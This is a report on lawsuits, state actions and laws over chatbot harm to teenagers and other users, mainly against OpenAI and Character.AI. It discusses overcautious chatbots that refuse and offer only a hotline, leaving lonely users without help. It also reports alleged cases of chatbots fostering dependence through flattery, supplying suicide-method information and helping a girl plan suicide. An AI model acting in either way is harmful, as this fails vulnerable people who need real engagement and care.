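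California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and against the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. Once the family shows that the design contributed to the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps the families a lot because OpenAI has nearly all the data.

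The second test may be hard to apply to a language model because retraining a model can change all its replies, whereas an engineer can swap one valve for a safer one and leave the rest alone. The families' best answer is probably to focus on parts OpenAI can change separately, such as memory, session limits and what happens after a message sets off an alarm.

A plaintiff can prove causation with less certainty than a scientist would require, and only has to show that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the death. But courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, not as something the defendant legally caused. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to protect the person.

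A death counts as damage. Damage is harder to prove for a teenager who survived with no physical injury, which is another reason milder harms rarely reach a court.

To prove negligence, the families also have to show that OpenAI owed the user a duty of care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. That precedent would help OpenAI most against claims that ChatGPT failed to get anyone involved, and much less against the claim that it gave a boy information about suicide methods, which nobody accused the pastors of doing.

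### The companies' defences

Companies argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, partly on First Amendment grounds. But in 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and ruled that the First Amendment did not protect what she told him.

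Unlike Osbourne, who sang to the public, she was talking to one person she knew was in danger. A chatbot's conversation with a suicidal boy looks more like hers, although a court would first have to decide whose speech the chatbot's words are. Judges have also become less willing to treat everything software does as speech. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users find interesting are not protected speech. That ruling is about algorithms that choose posts, though, so it may not apply to a chatbot, which writes sentences.

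Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* lists Section 230 among OpenAI's defences in the Raine case. This 1996 federal law says an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provides. It still defeats many lawsuits. For example, a California judge used it in September 2026 to dismiss a suit over fraudulent apps in Google's store, though the plaintiffs could amend their complaint (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). Other people made those apps, but ChatGPT itself generated its replies to Adam Raine. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it doesn't cover generative AI, so this looks like one of OpenAI's weaker arguments.

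Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that OpenAI also blames the boy's actions on his misuse of the platform. In California, misuse is a full defence only if the maker could not have foreseen it. OpenAI's terms prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, which is good evidence that it foresaw this kind of misuse. A jury could still assign part of the fault to a user and reduce the award.

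A history of suicidal thoughts doesn't block a claim either, because a defendant generally can't escape liability on the grounds that the injured person was already vulnerable. That history matters mainly to whether the chatbot made a difference. Since January 2026, a California law has also barred developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### How courts have ruled

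The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, when Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protects its characters' words. Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that early stage. Bloomberg Law reported this as a rejection of the argument, but the company could have raised it again later.

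The judge also let the claims about defective design and missing warnings continue, treating the app as a product only for Garcia's complaints about its design, not those about the ideas its characters expressed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the companies' side, describes the product question as still open. That is consistent with the ruling, because a judge who refuses to dismiss a case decides only that the plaintiff could win if the allegations are true.

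Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment instead in the Florida case, so that ruling is not an example. No court seems to have decided whether Section 230 applies in a case about a teenager and a chatbot.

Garcia's case settled in January 2026, on undisclosed terms, before a court could decide any of this. Character.AI's bankruptcy then showed another limit of liability. On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11, which lets it reorganise or sell itself under a court's supervision. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as saying that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had left it short of cash.

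According to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, Character.AI has more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million. A sale at that price wouldn't cover the debt, and a family that sued now would compete with over 200 other parties for the money. Liability can do little to deter a company that already can't pay its debts. Suing a richer partner can help, which is presumably one reason Garcia also sued Google. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) puts Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI at $2.7 billion.

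| Lawsuits | Filed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Families against Character.AI and Google | From October 2024 | Several settled, Character.AI bankrupt |
| Coordinated California cases against OpenAI | From August 2025 | 33 suits before one judge, no trial yet |
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman | 1 June 2026 | Pending |
| Eight states against OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | Pending in eight state courts |
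| A 13-year-old girl's case against Google | Reported November 2026 | Newly filed |

### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, combined twelve suits against OpenAI into one Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP 5431), California's way of handling similar cases from different counties together. His order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), shows that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Coordination saves everyone from arguing the same points twelve times, but the Raines had reason to object, because they had filed months before the others and the order paused their case until a new judge took over.

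The plaintiffs who asked for coordination say ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability are design defects that made users dependent. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes claims about delusions as well as suicide. Only some of the cases involve teenagers, so the first trial could easily be about an adult.

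By a hearing in July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation could take years, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, had 33 suits before him by 1 December. He does not seem to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it was defective or whether it contributed to anyone's death.

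In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a related federal suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling decides only that a federal court can hear the case alongside the state ones.

Google, like OpenAI, faces a lawsuit over its general-purpose chatbot. The suit alleges that Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026). No court has tested this allegation.

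### The state lawsuits

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is dangerous and has contributed to suicides and mass shootings, and it asks the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The Florida Attorney General claims that Altman "personally directed" the product's design and safety policies. If the court held him liable, the ruling would change the incentives of people running AI companies more than a fine, which a company can treat as a business expense.

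Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed in October. They share lawyers and much of the text of their complaints, but each sued in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the main charge is that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by saying its product was safe when it was not. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. When OpenAI answered the Raines' suit in November 2025, it pointed to new parental controls and a council of experts advising it on safeguards, according to Particle.news.

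In a deception case, the states can try to show that OpenAI's claims were false without proving that ChatGPT contributed to any particular death, which is the hardest problem in the families' suits. But a company could comply by promising less. A more honest warning label would be useful to parents, but it wouldn't improve the chatbot's responses. For that, the states would need a court order or a settlement that changes the product, as they got from Meta in August.

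### Chatbot laws and inquiries

Laws can require changes before anyone is hurt. The US has no federal law specifically about companion chatbots, but several states have one.

| Measure | Status | Who it covers | What it mainly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet social needs | Minors the operator doesn't know about |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Chatbots that sustain a personal relationship | Anything specific to minors |
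| GUARD Act (federal) | Proposed in October 2025 | Chatbots generally, with a ban on companions for minors | Teenagers confiding in tools that don't count as companions |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened in September 2025 | Seven companies | It imposes no safety duties |
| Australia's online safety codes | In force since March 2026 | Several online services, including companion chatbots | Harm from replies that contain no forbidden content |

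California's law requires chatbot operators to have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law defines chatbots broadly enough that it probably covers ChatGPT, although OpenAI could dispute this.

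New York also requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, and to remind users every three hours that the chatbot is not a person. The reminder goes to all users, so operators don't need to know anyone's age. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Both laws do more to put a crisis number on the screen than to shape what happens afterwards. Many of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested would meet the referral requirement and still drop the subject after one refusal. Most teenagers' sessions also usually end before a three-hour reminder would appear. The reminder may help a teenager who talks to a chatbot all evening, but there is little evidence that reminding lonely people that a chatbot is a program makes them less attached to it.

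The GUARD Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is much stricter. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, and fine companies up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering chatbots that encourage suicide. Congress does not appear to have passed it. A ban on companions would still leave unclear whether ChatGPT counts as one when a teenager uses it that way, and adults would have to prove their age even for ordinary questions, such as one about a recipe.

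The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children, monitor them after release and make money from engagement. The companies must comply, so the agency may have received the records that outside researchers want. It doesn't seem to have published any findings. A similar inquiry into social media took from December 2020 to September 2024 to produce a report.

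Australia's codes require services to keep under-18s away from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes cover many products but, like any list of forbidden content, they would not cover a friendly conversation that gradually isolates a girl from her friends.

Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 come closest to filling the gap left by referrals. When a user of a human-like chatbot explicitly mentions suicide, the rules would require a person to take over the conversation and the company to notify a guardian or emergency contact. This might well save some lives, but it would also require many trained staff, give the company more reason to monitor private conversations, and involve a guardian automatically even when the guardian is part of the danger.

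### How drug and car regulators find a dangerous product

The laws above mostly set duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Regulators of medicines and cars also expect some dangers to get past every test, so they have a separate system for finding them after release.

When an American drug company learns of a serious side effect that isn't on the label, it has 15 days to report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors and patients can report too. Analysts then look for a signal, which is a pattern that deserves investigation. One simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

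(share of this drug's reports that mention the problem) / (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

The same measure would work for chatbots. If 30 of 1,000 reports about one model concerned self-harm, compared with 200 of 20,000 reports about all the others, the ratio would be 3% / 1%, or 3. Analysts commonly treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if it is based on three or more cases and passes a statistical test. They can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people use the product. But it is easy to distort, because a widely reported lawsuit would prompt more people to report the chatbot involved for the problem alleged in the suit.

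A signal is only a reason to investigate further. The FDA can then examine medical records or trial data, and if the danger is real, it can require a new warning or push for the drug's withdrawal.

Car makers have to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regular figures on deaths, injuries and complaints. The agency's engineers look for clusters and open investigations, and the agency can order a recall if the maker doesn't start one. A maker that discovers a safety defect has five working days to tell the agency, and it must notify owners and fix the fault for free. Many recall repairs are now software updates, which car makers can send wirelessly, much as OpenAI replaces a model.

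These systems can fail badly. General Motors sold cars with a faulty ignition switch for years before it began recalling them in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. The car regulator had considered investigating in 2007 but decided not to. An important clue came from a lawsuit over the death of Brooke Melton, when an engineer working for her family found that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. Lawsuits can reveal what monitoring missed, but General Motors settled this one confidentially in 2013, months before the recall, while people were still driving the cars.

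### What exists for chatbots

A comparable system for chatbots would need at least the following:

| Step | What it would require | What exists in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A duty to report deaths, attempts and serious failures within days | Volunteer databases, press reports and lawsuits |
| Identifying the product | The exact model, system prompt and settings, with the log preserved | Company records, which outsiders rarely see |
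| Measuring exposure | The number of relevant conversations | One OpenAI estimate from October 2025 |
| Investigation | An agency that can obtain logs and test the model | The FTC and state attorneys general can demand records |
| Correction | Power to order a change or withdrawal, then check the result | Court orders and settlements, one case at a time |

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the law covers catastrophic dangers such as loss of control over a model. A single teenager's death after a conversation wouldn't normally qualify. Another California law, SB 243, requires companion chatbot operators to send the state annual reports from July 2027, including how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will measure how often the safeguard worked as designed, not how often the chatbot said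 something dangerous. It would rise if more users were in distress, if detection improved, or if the chatbot started giving hotline numbers in response to unrelated questions.

A better report would include the chatbot's failures. For example, whenever a family, coroner or hospital told a company about a user's suicide or attempt, the company could have to review the user's last month of conversations and report any reply that broke its own rules. This wouldn't require proof that the chatbot contributed. Reports of suspected drug side effects don't require proof of cause either, because investigators examine that question afterwards.

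Companies will worry that such reports would become evidence against them, which gives them a reason not to look for harm. The Raines' lawyers, for example, have used OpenAI's own moderation scores against it. In aviation, pilots who send safety reports to a system run by NASA often avoid a penalty for unintentional mistakes. A chatbot law could similarly keep the report out of court while still letting families obtain the original logs.

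### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model that is blamed in most of the California lawsuits, from ChatGPT. This is the closest thing to a chatbot recall so far.

As a recall, the model's withdrawal was slow, coming ten months after Adam Raine's death and more than five months after his parents sued. The technical work can't explain the delay, since OpenAI had begun withdrawing the April 2025 update within days of releasing it. Paying users' attachment to the model probably explains more of it.

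OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT also lacked most of what makes a recall useful. No regulator ordered it, and OpenAI didn't describe a defect. The company said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's audience, that was still probably hundreds of thousands of people, likely including those most attached to the model. They got two weeks' notice. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products, so some users may have used it again under another name.

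In the first switch, in August 2025, hundreds of millions of people moved from one model to another in a day, and some of them then moved back. With a proper monitoring system, OpenAI could have compared signs of crisis, late-night use and contact with helplines before and after each change. If it did, it hasn't published the results.

Withdrawing one version also doesn't fix faults that its successors share. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the shared issue in the coordinated cases as whether GPT-4o is a defective product. Mathias Habib's case doesn't fit that description well, because the reply his family objects to most came about six weeks after GPT-4o was withdrawn. A car regulator would check whether the new model has the same part. The equivalent check for chatbots would be to run the conversations that went wrong on each later model, which takes little work once an investigator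 has the logs.

### Delay, secrecy and over-caution

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for about 15 months. A lawsuit over it could take several years, so a jury may judge a design that OpenAI has long since replaced. The verdict would still affect how much companies spend on the next model. Lawsuits can also have an effect well before a verdict. Character.AI, for example, closed open-ended chat to teenagers while its cases were pending. Chambers also notes that even a company that wins may first have to hand over documents about its design decisions and internal tests.

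Settlements can keep those documents from the public. In the social media litigation, YouTube reached a confidential settlement a month before a trial in Los Angeles (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). Snap settled with two plaintiffs while lawyers were choosing the jury for another, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. It would be unfair to blame families for settling, because a trial means years of hearing strangers argue about their child's worst weeks, and they might lose. But each settlement that seals the evidence leaves other parents, and engineers at other companies, knowing less than they could. States are better placed to insist on publication because they don't need the money as much as families do.

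Over-caution is harder to fix because nobody sues when a chatbot refuses to talk and a lonely teenager gives up looking for help. A company can be sued over a conversation that ended in a death. If liability makes every conversation about suicide look like a legal risk, the legally safest response may be for the chatbot to give a hotline number and say nothing else.

Medicine has had a similar experience. In 2004 the FDA added its strongest warning to antidepressants for young people, because trials had found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those taking them and 2% of those taking a placebo. None of the trial participants had died by suicide. Christine Lu and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2014 that after the warning, antidepressant use among adolescents fell by almost a third compared with the earlier trend, while an indirect measure of suicide attempts rose by about a fifth.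 Critics disputed that measure, and deaths did not clearly change. But the warning may have done harm, which is a good reason to track what happens to teenagers after a restriction as carefully as before it.

In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangers. He thought it could amount to a ban on minors using such tools at all. Given how often even the best chatbots fail in tests, he was probably right about the effect, though the bill's supporters might say they intended it.

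Differences between state laws are a smaller problem than companies suggest, at least for now. A company can meet both California's and New York's reminder rules by reminding every user every three hours. Conflicts are more likely over what a chatbot should say. Illinois has banned AI therapy since August 2025, and a cautious lawyer might tell a company that asking a distressed teenager careful questions about suicide comes too close to therapy, even though clinicians consider those questions essential. A federal standard could settle such conflicts, but it could also replace stronger state laws with weaker federal rules. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump called for a federal framework that would leave state child safety laws in place.
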